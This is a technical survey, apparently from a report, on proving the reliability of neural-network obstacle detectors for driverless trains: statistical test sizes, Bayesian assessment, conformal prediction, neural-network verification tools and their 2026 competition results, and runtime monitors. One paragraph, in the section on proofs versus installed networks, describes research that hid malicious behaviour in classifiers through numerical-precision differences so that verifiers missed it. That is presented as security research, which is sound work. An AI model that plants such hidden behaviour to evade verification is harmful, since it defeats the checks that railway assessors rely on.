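Ricky Butler and George Finelli reach the same conclusion about test time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also show that a developer cannot avoid the long test by testing several separately written programs to modest failure rates and multiplying those rates. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently. To confirm independence by testing, the developer would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as failures of the complete system, so the test would take just as long.

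Neither argument rules out testing for safe.trAIn's 1% target, which is modest by these standards, but both apply to the Bremen target. The Bremen researchers test each channel for a miss rate of about 4%, which is feasible, and then multiply the rates of six channels. Butler and Finelli reject that multiplication unless there is separate evidence that the channels fail independently.

### Using what the assessor already knows

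Littlewood and Strigini's observer starts from ignorance, but an assessor may know how the supplier developed the detector and how similar ones have performed. In Bayesian inference, the assessor uses this knowledge to assign a probability to every possible miss rate (the prior distribution), then updates these probabilities with the test results. However, nobody can justify a complete prior distribution, and its arbitrary details can change the answer.

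Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this by requiring only a few statements from the assessor. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced the method, which gives the most pessimistic result that the evidence allows. Salako and Muhammad describe several kinds of statement, such as confidence that the software meets an engineering target, experience with similar earlier systems, a probability that the software contains no faults, and a practical lower limit on its failure probability.

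To see how this works, suppose the assessor is willing to say only that the detector misses at most a share ε of people, with probability θ. The most pessimistic distribution that fits this statement puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit p that the supplier wants to prove. After n encounters without a miss, the probability that the detector meets the limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / ( θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ )

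For p = 1% and ε = 0.1%, reaching 95% takes the following number of encounters:

| Prior confidence that the detector misses at most 0.1% | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 20% | 479 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior confidence of 90% that the detector is ten times better than required reduces the 299 encounters in the ordinary test by nearly three quarters, but confidence of 50% does not reduce them at all. The assessor therefore needs good evidence of such a large margin, and this evidence hardly exists for a new kind of learned component. The assessor also cannot plausibly assume that a network has no faults, although this may be reasonable for a small conventional program. Even the reduction from 90% confidence is too small for the strictest targets. If the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, proving that it is at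 most 10⁻⁷ per hour still takes 8.3 million hours of testing.

A failure adds more to the required testing under CBI than in the ordinary test. The most pessimistic distribution could give a good detector a miss probability of zero, which a single miss would disprove, so after a miss the assessor must also state a lower limit for that probability. If the limit is 0.01% and the prior confidence is 90%, one miss raises the required number of encounters from 83 to 539, compared with an increase from 299 to 473 in the ordinary test.

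Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend CBI to tests that may depend on each other. They find that without enough initial confidence in the software, testing is futile, because a long run of good results eventually lowers that confidence. In some scenarios, a test with no failures gives less confidence than a test with a few. A plausible reason is that an unbroken run of successes may show that the trials were near-copies of each other, as they would be if a supplier staged the same easy encounter 300 times.

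An operator may care more about the chance of a miss in the coming year than about the value of p. Salako and Muhammad (2025) address this directly in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, where they derive the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

### The Bremen test

Peleska and colleagues propose a test that takes account of how the network processes images. For comparison, they calculate that a plain random test would need 367,702 images of obstacles to estimate a miss rate of about 4% to within 0.1 percentage points, at 99.9% confidence. They need so many because they want a precise estimate. On the planning formula above, about 760 independent encounters would be enough to show that a detector with a true miss rate of 2% stays below 4%, with a 5% risk of error either way.

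Their main objection to the plain test is that nobody can show that the images are independent from the network's point of view. People choose obstacles that look different to them, but the network may process these in the same way, and large parts of it may remain untested. The Bremen test therefore proceeds as follows:

1. Developers sort the training and validation images by label and by the network's answer. The dangerous group contains images that show an obstacle but that the network classifies as clear.
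2. An algorithm divides each group into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without any change in the network's answer.
3. Testers draw batches of new images at random, each large enough to include every known class. If an image belongs to a new class, they add the class and enlarge the batches if necessary.
4. They calculate the share of dangerous misses in each batch. The average of these shares is the estimate, and the spread between batches gives its upper limit.
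5. They estimate how common a class could be without having appeared in any batch, and assume that the network would miss every obstacle in it.

The published example uses invented inputs. It assumes ten types of obstacle, with at most two present at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of dangerous misses, for a total of 165. Across five batches of 90,000 images, the estimated failure probability averages 2.0%, with an upper limit of about 2.1% at 99.9% confidence. An undiscovered class would account for at most one image in 100,000. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* uses this kind of test at the start of a five-step analysis that ends with the six-channel detector.

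The classes contribute less to this result than the description suggests, because the upper limit comes from counting misses in 450,000 random images. The ordinary formula gives practically the same limit for those images without the classes, which only determine the size of the batches and help testers look for unknown behaviour. The limit is valid however the network works inside, provided that testers draw the images at random from the traffic in which the train will run. Sorting hand-picked images into classes does not make them a random sample.

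The 2.1% is also a share of all images, half of which show no obstacle in the example. Among images with an obstacle, the limit is about 4.2%. This is slightly above the 4% used for the six channels and makes little difference to that calculation, but a supplier who compared 2.1% with a permitted PFD would understate the miss rate by half.

The bound holds only if the images are random and independent, the labels are correct and the network is frozen. It applies to single images, so the supplier still has to convert it into a miss rate per encounter. The search for unknown classes also requires the number of classes to stay manageable. The researchers have tried the partitioning only on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, where they treated 0, 1 and 2 as obstacles and the other digits as a clear track. The network dangerously misclassified 6 of the 60,000 training images but 52 of the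 10,000 test images. Training data may therefore contain very few examples of the classes that later lead to dangerous errors. Each digit image has 784 grey pixels, whereas a railway camera records millions of coloured ones, and the algorithm might divide such images into far more classes than any batch could cover.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* questions whether the method's partitioning can work for more complex recognition systems, and objects that the evaluation relies on the training data and assumes that these data are complete and representative. The criticism is slightly too harsh, because the Bremen testers use new images for the final count and add classes that the training data lacked. But if the new images have the same gaps as the training images, the test cannot reveal them.

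### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for a network's outputs and requires no assumptions about how the network works. A supplier measures the network's errors on labelled examples not used in training, then widens all future outputs by a margin large enough to cover nearly all of those errors.

In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) applied the method to images from the driver's viewpoint. They compared several detectors, chose the most promising, and corrected the height and width of its boxes around signals to reach a preset probability of success. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) continues this railway work with a related method that limits the average of a chosen loss, such as the share of missed objects.

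To take an invented example, suppose a supplier has 999 labelled signals and wants its boxes to contain the whole signal in 99% of cases. It measures how many pixels each predicted box would have to grow to contain the signal, and sorts the 999 results. In general, for n examples and a permitted error a, it takes the value at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up

which here is the 990th smallest. If that value is 12 pixels, the supplier enlarges every box by 12 pixels on each side. The next signal then lies inside its box with a probability of at least 99%.

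The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the examples and the new case are equally likely to occur in any order. Random draws from the same traffic satisfy this condition. It fails if the examples come from summer and the train runs in winter, or if the examples show dummies and the train encounters people. Successive frames from one video also violate it.

A missed person has no box to enlarge, so the supplier can instead lower the confidence at which the detector reports a person until it misses few enough people in the examples. The rule for limiting the average loss requires (misses + 1)/(n + 1) to be at most a. With 299 examples and a limit of 1%, it permits two misses, although the ordinary test permitted none, because the guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the supplier might have collected. For a setting that just meets the rule with two misses, the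 true miss rate exceeds 1% in about 42% of such sets. An assessor who has to approve one detector with one setting should therefore ask for the ordinary confidence limit. The 1993 limits also apply to conformal prediction, because the rule needs about ten million examples for an error probability of 10⁻⁷.

### Where the trials can come from

Simulation is the cheapest source of evidence, and safe.trAIn planned to use it, though according to Meller and colleagues the project did not aim for a complete safety demonstration. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes drawing encounters at random from a model of the line. A simulator can draw thousands this way, and they are independent by design. However, synthetic images still differ from real ones. To show that the detector misses on real track at most 0.5% of the people it finds in the simulator, a supplier needs 598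 matched pairs of simulated and real encounters without such a miss. That is twice the number of real encounters needed to test directly for a 1% miss rate.

Staged encounters on real track are probably the best main source of evidence for a PFD of 1%. The detector works with its real cameras in real weather, and at ten encounters a day the supplier could complete 299 in about a month. But one month would not cover every season, and testing at a single site would make the results dependent. The supplier should therefore spread the tests over several sites and seasons, and choose clothing, posture, position and time of day at random from a written plan. The statistical limit then applies to the encounters that the plan describes, but it does not establish whether people on the line behave as the plan assumes.

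Shadow operation alongside a human driver, which Siemens planned for its second train in Stuttgart, tests the detector on real people in their natural mix of conditions, and a miss causes no accident. The main drawback is the 300 train-years it would take. People who cross far ahead of the train are more common than dangerous encounters and could add trials at long range, although they may differ from people who stay on the track.

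Testers also have to find the people the detector missed. The driver's reports are not enough because, like incomplete labels, they leave out people who are hard to see. Recording only when the driver or the detector reacts has the same flaw. It is better to record continuously and use later images to check earlier ones, since a person barely visible at 300 metres is usually obvious at 50. Salako and Muhammad describe a precedent, an American field trial of connected cars that recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video. Analysts later sorted the results into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system was right not to alert.

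Outcomes are easier to judge in shadow operation than after the detector takes control. Once the system brakes the train, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. In shadow operation the detector does not affect the train, so analysts can compare its output directly with later images. The driver may still sound the horn or brake, so they must calculate whether braking on the detector's report would have stopped the train in time.

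The log must also distinguish failures to detect a person from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records only that the software failed, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

Shadow operation can continue while the railway gradually extends driverless running. Salako and Muhammad describe Bishop and colleagues' proposal that operators of autonomous cars start with limited use and expand it as failure-free operation strengthens the conservative prediction for the next period. A railway could begin with a few driverless trains at 40 km/h and keep drivers on the others, whose detectors would continue in shadow operation and add encounters to the test. With one encounter per train each year, 100 trains would still need three years to reach 299 encounters, and the supplier would have to leave the network unchanged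 throughout.

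## Proving properties of the trained network

A proof can cover every image in a region of the input space, including images that no camera has recorded, while a test covers only the images the detector is given. Current tools often produce such proofs within seconds for networks with a handful of physical inputs. For a person detector they can prove much less, mainly that its answer stays the same when the pixels of one chosen image become slightly brighter or darker. Nobody has found a way to write "a person is on the track" as a condition on pixels, so a supplier cannot state the requirement to detect people in a form that a tool could prove.

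### What a proof has to show

Signalling engineers have long used proofs for interlocking software. They write the requirement as a logical statement about the program's own variables, for example

for every reachable state: if route r is open, every set of points in r is locked

and then prove that no sequence of events can break it. The B method, which KI-LOK used for its steering system, expresses such statements in first-order logic and set theory. Industry has used it for over 25 years to generate software that is correct by construction, according to *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, and railway engineers have also modelled a variant of ETCS with it.

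A claim about a network has the same outline. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines it with a set of inputs X and a set of permitted outputs A:

for every x in X: f(x) lies in A

where f is again the network's calculation, with its parameters frozen. The trouble lies in X. "Route r is open" is a variable in the interlocking program, but no variable records whether an image shows a person on the track. A formula that picked out exactly those images would itself be a perfect person detector, and the supplier could install it instead of the network.

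Researchers usually avoid this problem by proving local robustness. They take one labelled image x* and let X contain every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel. The network is robust at x* if it gives the same answer for every image in X. If x* shows a person, for example, the score for "person" must stay above the score for "clear" throughout X. An image in X that changes the answer is called an adversarial example.

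Lefebvre Renard and colleagues stress that robustness in this sense is a property of a single input, whereas generalisation concerns performance on unseen data. A detector could be robust at every test image and still miss the next person on the line. If it misses a person in a test image and is robust at that image, the proof shows that it misses the person in every similar image too.

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A safety case depends on soundness, whereas incompleteness only means that the supplier cannot use some true claims because the verifier fails to prove them.

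### How the tools work

Many networks are built from weighted sums followed by the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Constraint solving treats the network as a system of equations and inequalities. If z can lie anywhere between a negative value l and a positive value u, the solver describes y = ReLU(z) with a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

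y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

With a = 1 these conditions force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. The solver adds the opposite of the requirement, such as "the score for clear is higher", and searches for an input that satisfies all the conditions. If no such input exists, the requirement holds. The method is exact, but 300 undecided switches allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Solvers can discard most of them in large groups, but in the worst case solving time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

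Bound propagation is much faster because it calculates only a range for each value. Take a network with a single neuron,

ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5)

where x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. The sum is smallest when x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 0.6, which gives 1.7, and largest when they are 1.1 and 0.4, which gives 2.3. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the output lies in [1.7, 2.3]. If the requirement is that it always exceeds 1.5, two short calculations have proved it for infinitely many inputs.

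In larger networks the ranges become too wide, because interval arithmetic treats related values as if they could vary separately. This is called the dependency problem. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but if x lies in [0.9, 1.1], interval arithmetic gives each term the range [0.9, 1.1] and the difference the range [−0.2, 0.2]. This result is sound, since the range contains 0, but it is too wide to prove that the output stays below 0.1. These errors build up in a real network, where thousands of neurons share the same inputs.

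Modern tools therefore carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. In the example, they would replace ReLU(x) with x, subtract, and get exactly 0. This works less well when a neuron's input could be negative or positive. If x lies in [−1, 1], the tool can enclose ReLU(x) between two straight lines, x/2 below and (x + 1)/2 above. The difference then lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which is narrower than the [−1, 1] from interval arithmetic but still not exactly 0.

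Branch and bound removes this remaining looseness by dividing the problem. Both terms are 0 when x is negative and equal to x when it is positive, so their difference is 0 in each half and the proof is complete. If a half is still undecided, the tool divides it again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. Halving the range of each of five inputs creates 32 smaller problems, but doing the same for the 8,112 colour values of a 52-by-52-pixel image would create 2⁸¹¹². For images, tools therefore usually divide on whether individual neurons are above or below zero.

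### The state of the tools in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares verifiers on common problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Eleven teams took part, up from eight the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

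The main track contained 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-based bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 (94%), including 1,182 in which it found a counterexample showing that the network violated the property. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, although its two developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

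These are the winner's results on some of the tasks:

| Task | Network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions between aircraft | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Detecting objects | Small version of YOLO, images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifying images | VGG16, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying images | Vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
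| Reading traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property set for VGG16, partly because some of them let only a few pixels vary, but left more than a third of the problems unsolved for transformers that are about 2,000 times smaller but contain more complicated functions. The share of problems solved is also a poor guide to results on an ordinary network, because the organisers of several tasks had removed problems that were too easy.

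Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers, 1,135 in all. These covered both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. One new tool received 955 of the penalties, partly because of a bug in its counterexample output. The winner received one. False proofs are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer to most problems, and the organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, 77 more than the winner. That may be correct, but the task's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a mistake could easily have gone unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on other tasks.

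An assessor should therefore not accept one tool's proof without an independent check. Using two independently written verifiers would help, but it would be better for the verifier to output its proof in a form that a small, conventional program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### How far this reaches for perception

The YOLO task comes closest to the running example. Its property holds if, under every permitted disturbance of the image, at least one box still detects the object with sufficient confidence. This is the right form for detecting people because it rules out misses but allows extra boxes. However, the network is a reduced version built to be easier to verify, and its images have about 2,700 pixels, where a railway camera may have two million. If the supplier scaled the whole camera image down to that size, a person nine pixels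 wide at 110 metres would shrink to a quarter of a pixel.

The traffic-sign results are a reason for caution about using a network to read railway signals. The best of the three networks classified 96% of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved any robustness property for these networks. The winning tool found altered images that changed the network's answer in 36 of 45 cases.

Developers can train networks so that proofs become easier, but ordinary accuracy suffers. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures, the results were:

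| Permitted change per pixel, of 255 brightness levels | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |

A supplier that needs to detect 99% of people could hardly accept a training method that lowers ordinary accuracy so much, although certified accuracy on everyday pictures can't be converted into recall on a railway.

VNN-COMP 2026 has no railway task. One reason for the scarcity of railway cases may be that, as Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write, railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. They recommend robustness certificates as a step towards safety-related use, and point to networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant K. This constant limits how fast the output can change:

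‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

If the winning score leads by a margin m, and L is a Lipschitz constant for that margin, no change to the image smaller than m/L can alter the answer. This certified distance is quick enough to calculate for every image, so the train could switch to a fallback when it is too small. However, it offers weak protection against missed people, because a detector that confidently overlooks someone has a large margin for "clear" and therefore a large certified distance.

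Aviation has a comparable perception problem in camera-based landing. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes work that uses formal verification to give robustness guarantees for networks that find fixed reference points in the image. The landing system then uses these points to work out the aircraft's position and orientation. This task is easier to specify than finding people, because a runway has a known shape and location. Even so, *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that work on runway landing and lane tracking relies on approximations, such as a simplified network or a mathematical model of how the camera forms its image.

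### The missing definition of a person

A change of two brightness levels in each pixel is barely visible. If a person in a dark coat in front of pale ballast takes half a step sideways, pixels at the edge of the coat may change from level 40 to level 140, far outside any region in the table above. A proof for the region around the first image then does not cover the next image of the same person in the same encounter. It also does not increase the number of independent encounters on which the statistical limits depend.

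Proofs about camera movement have the same problem of scale. In one VNN-COMP task, verification tools check whether a network still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties. That rotation shifts the view by about half a millimetre at a distance of 110 metres, and a camera on a moving train shakes far more than that.

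*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper whose contributors include engineers from SNCF, lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges, separately from robustness and verifiability. The separation is useful because faster verifiers would not provide the missing definition. With unlimited computing time, a supplier could prove robustness for larger regions around more images, but people would still have to choose and label those images.

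A more promising idea is to put an image generator, itself a neural network, in front of the detector. In another VNN-COMP task, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Of 21 such properties, the winning verifier proved eight and refuted 12.

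In the same arrangement on a railway, the generator's inputs could specify that a person stands on the track 110 metres ahead, with further numbers for clothing and light. The requirement would then cover a range of encounters instead of one picture. But the proof would hold only for images that the generator can produce, and the gap between synthetic and real images remains unresolved. The generated images in the competition were at most 64 by 64 pixels.

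### Differences between the proof and the installed network

Most verifiers model the network as calculating with exact real numbers, but a train's computer rounds after every operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms. In the common double-precision format, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down to 2⁵³.

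Szász and colleagues used this effect to hide malicious behaviour in networks that recognise handwritten digits. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the hidden behaviour. Another network's accuracy on a graphics processor depended on whether it processed images one at a time or in groups of ten. These are deliberate attacks, so they matter most to a supplier that buys a trained network.

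Rounding errors seem to affect ordinary networks far less. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for test images that a certifier had wrongly declared robust, where a nearby image changed the network's answer. On three normally trained networks in single precision, he found none at the usual distances. After he altered one of them to magnify rounding errors, its accuracy fell by only 0.07 percentage points, but at least 24 of 9,549 certificates were false. The certifier overestimates the network's sensitivity, which leaves some margin for rounding errors. A complete verifier has no such margin, so rounding can more easily make its proofs false.

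The program that issues the certificates can also be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier certifiers were unsound in some circumstances, in ways that could be exploited, and wrote a certifier whose code they proved correct. Its guarantee assumed that the network used exact arithmetic, but Murray's newer method also accounts for the network's rounding.

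The larger concern for a train is quantisation, storing parameters and intermediate results with fewer bits so that the network fits on a small computer. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) describes this as common practice on embedded devices and warns that it can void a proof, particularly for inputs close to a decision boundary. When Murray ran the same networks in half precision instead of single precision, his search found false certificates at distances several thousand times larger.

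A supplier should therefore prove properties of the quantised network that it will install. In principle this need not be much harder than proving them for a network with exact arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that, for requirements made of linear inequalities, the problem stays in the same complexity class, NP. A railway supplier also has an advantage over a cloud service because it can fix the processor, the software library and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues expect sound proofs to be achievable under such conditions if the verifier accounts for every detail of the calculation. The supplier would have to repeat the proof when it replaces the computer, probably during the train's life.

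### Where proof fits better

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, in the first row of the competition table, are the best-documented example. They advise a pilot whether and how to turn when another aircraft approaches. Each network's five inputs describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and engineers can write requirements in those terms. One requirement is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. This requirement covers a continuous range of situations and needs no recorded example as a starting point.

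The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check. The 47 counterexamples are as useful as the proofs, because each identifies a situation that the developers must correct or exclude before relying on the network.

A network that helps drive a train could have similar inputs, such as speed, gradient and distance to the end of the movement authority. The supplier might require that the network never commands traction when the braking distance exceeds the remaining distance, and that a shorter remaining distance never leads to weaker braking. ATP would still stop the train if the network were wrong, so the proof would mainly help prevent unnecessary interventions.

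In a VNN-COMP task on adaptive cruise control for cars, the winning tool settled all 50 properties, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Two other tools each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one property received both a proof and a counterexample. None of the three tools lost points, probably because the competition allows for rounding by giving full points to a counterexample that misses the required output by no more than 0.0001. A railway supplier can avoid such conflicting results by proving a slightly stricter requirement than it needs.

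Position estimation needs more care, because the requirement refers to the true position, which the network never receives. The supplier has to add a model of the sensor. If d is the true distance since the last balise and s the relative error caused by wheel slip, the wheels report w = d · (1 + s). The supplier can then treat d and s as the inputs and try to prove that

|f(w) − d| ≤ 10 metres for every d from 0 to 1,000 metres and every s from −2% to 2%

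Passing on the wheel reading unchanged would violate this, since 2% of 1,000 metres is 20 metres. A network would need further inputs, such as acceleration, and the model would have to cover their errors too. A successful proof would hold for every journey between balises on which the sensor errors stay within the model. On wet leaves the wheels may slip by far more than 2%, so the supplier has to write that limit into the ODD and give the train a way to detect when it is exceeded.

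## Detecting departures from the operating conditions in service

A limit on wheel slip, fog or camera alignment protects people only while the train stays within it, so railway engineers use a runtime monitor, a separate onboard check that detects when the train exceeds the limit and triggers a safe reaction. A monitor for the weather or the state of a camera can use ordinary sensors and software. A monitor that checks for images unlike the training data is usually a learned component itself, and its false alarms could make the train unusable.

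### What a monitor is worth

Suppose that 1% of hazardous encounters happen outside the ODD, for instance in thicker fog than it permits, and that the detector misses the person in half of them. In general, such encounters add

q · m · (1 − c)

to the PFD, where q is the share of encounters outside the ODD, m the detector's miss rate there, and c the share of departures in which the train reacts safely. Without a monitor, the contribution is 0.5 percentage points, half of safe.trAIn's 1%. If a monitor catches 90% of departures, it falls to 0.05 points.

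The monitor also shortens the detector's test. Without the monitor, the detector may miss at most about 0.51% of people inside the ODD, and showing this at 95% confidence takes 592 encounters without a miss. With the monitor, the limit rises to 0.96%, and 311 encounters without a miss are enough.

The formula assumes that the monitor's misses are unrelated to the detector's. If the detector instead fails in every departure that the monitor misses, the contribution is 0.1 percentage points, which still fits within safe.trAIn's budget. The Bremen target of 10⁻⁷ per hour corresponds to a PFD of 0.05% on the line used earlier to compare the two targets, so departures alone would use up the whole allowance even if the misses were unrelated. Narrowing the ODD makes the detector's task easier but raises q, so more depends on the monitor.

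Noticing the departure is only part of c. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, set out the argument for an automated lorry that may not drive in heavy snowfall. The developer has to show that the lorry measures the snowfall correctly, recognises that it has left the ODD, and manoeuvres to a safe state. If these steps succeed in 96%, 99% and 95% of cases, only about 90% of departures end safely.

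### Checking the written limits

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they examine. An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the written limits. An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. A model monitor checks the network's internal values or output for signs of error.

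The invented ODD for a regional line required visibility of at least 300 metres. An ODD monitor could enforce this limit as follows:

1. A sensor at the front of the train measures visibility once a second.
2. A program checks the sensor. A reading that arrives late, never changes or contradicts a second sensor counts as a fault.
3. The program allows for measurement error. If the sensor can read 10% too high, any reading below 330 metres counts as a departure.
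4. After a departure, the program permits normal running only when the reading has stayed above 400 metres for five minutes. Otherwise the train would keep switching between modes.

The sensor measures only the air around the train, so its reading stays good even if a fog bank 100 metres ahead prevents the camera from seeing as far as the detector needs. On a mapped line, a conventional program can look in the camera image for a mast at a known distance. If it cannot find the edges of a mast 150 metres away, fog, dirt or ice may be preventing the camera from seeing that far.

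Monitoring needs to cover the computer system as well as external conditions such as weather. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists data flow and model latency among the things to monitor. If an image reaches the detector two seconds late, a train at 40 km/h has moved about 22 metres.

### Comparing images with the training data

A person in front of the striped noise barrier from the earlier example breaks no written limit. An out-of-distribution monitor might still notice that the scene is unusual. PixOOD is one such method, and de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, adapted it for railway use. It works in four steps:

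1. The program divides the image into patches 14 or 16 pixels wide. A network with fixed parameters turns each patch into a list of numbers describing its appearance.
2. For every class in the training data, such as vegetation or sky, a second network scores how well the patch matches. The program also measures how far the patch's numbers lie from the nearest of 1,000 typical examples of that class.
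3. From these two values, the program calculates F_c, the share of normal patches of class c that fit the class no better than this one does.
4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the largest F_c over all classes.

Suppose a patch shows the trunk of a fallen tree. The patch fits the vegetation class better than any other, but only 2% of normal vegetation patches fit that class as badly, so its score is 0.98.

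The railway version of PixOOD learned its 19 classes from RailSem19. People are one of those classes, so PixOOD should treat an ordinary person as normal. It may flag a cow or a boulder that the detector was never trained to find, but it is a poor safeguard against the detector missing a person.

### Measuring the network's own doubt

A model monitor might notice such a miss. Dario and colleagues list Monte Carlo dropout among the methods for estimating a network's uncertainty. This method runs the network several times on the same image, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off. The results vary little if the training data firmly determine the answer, and widely if they don't.

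Suppose five runs on the same image give scores for "person" in the area between the rails of 0.05, 0.02, 0.61, 0.10 and 0.47. The average is 0.25, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports nobody. But the standard deviation is 0.24, so a monitor with a limit of 0.1 would slow the train. This method needs five times as much computing for every image.

If all five runs give 0.02, the monitor reports no uncertainty, even if someone is standing there. This weakness is serious because the redundant image classifiers discussed earlier failed together most often when they were confident. There is also little railway experience with such monitoring. According to Meller and colleagues, the safe.trAIn architecture passes uncertainty estimates from the sensors to the fusion stage, but Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address demonstrating that uncertainty monitoring is reliable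 in service.

### What monitors have achieved in tests

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each type for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. For the model monitor, they collected the network's last-layer values for correct detections in training, grouped them, and recorded the range of each value in every group. In service, a detection whose values fit none of the groups is suspect.

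They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen before. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it badly or reported one that was not there. The figures are shares of all images:

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
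| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors roughly halved the undetected errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors in 8.2% of images, not much less than the monitors' 9.7%. The ODD and out-of-distribution monitors were each barely better than chance, while the model monitor caught almost twice as many errors as chance would.

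Leaving the ODD was a poor predictor of error, because the network was often right outside the ODD and often wrong inside it. An ODD monitor is still useful, because the supplier's test evidence applies only inside the ODD and the monitor keeps the train there.

The researchers also corrupted the images artificially. With strong noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, while the model monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. With a medium blur resembling frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught only 6.0 of those 38.6 percentage points, presumably because the blur left the four properties it checks within their usual ranges. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

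De Martino and colleagues tested PixOOD on Nesti and colleagues' 1,800 railway images with virtual obstacles. With the threshold set to find 95% of the obstacle pixels, the best version also flagged 29.8% of the normal pixels. Its average precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle, averaged across thresholds, was 56.8%.

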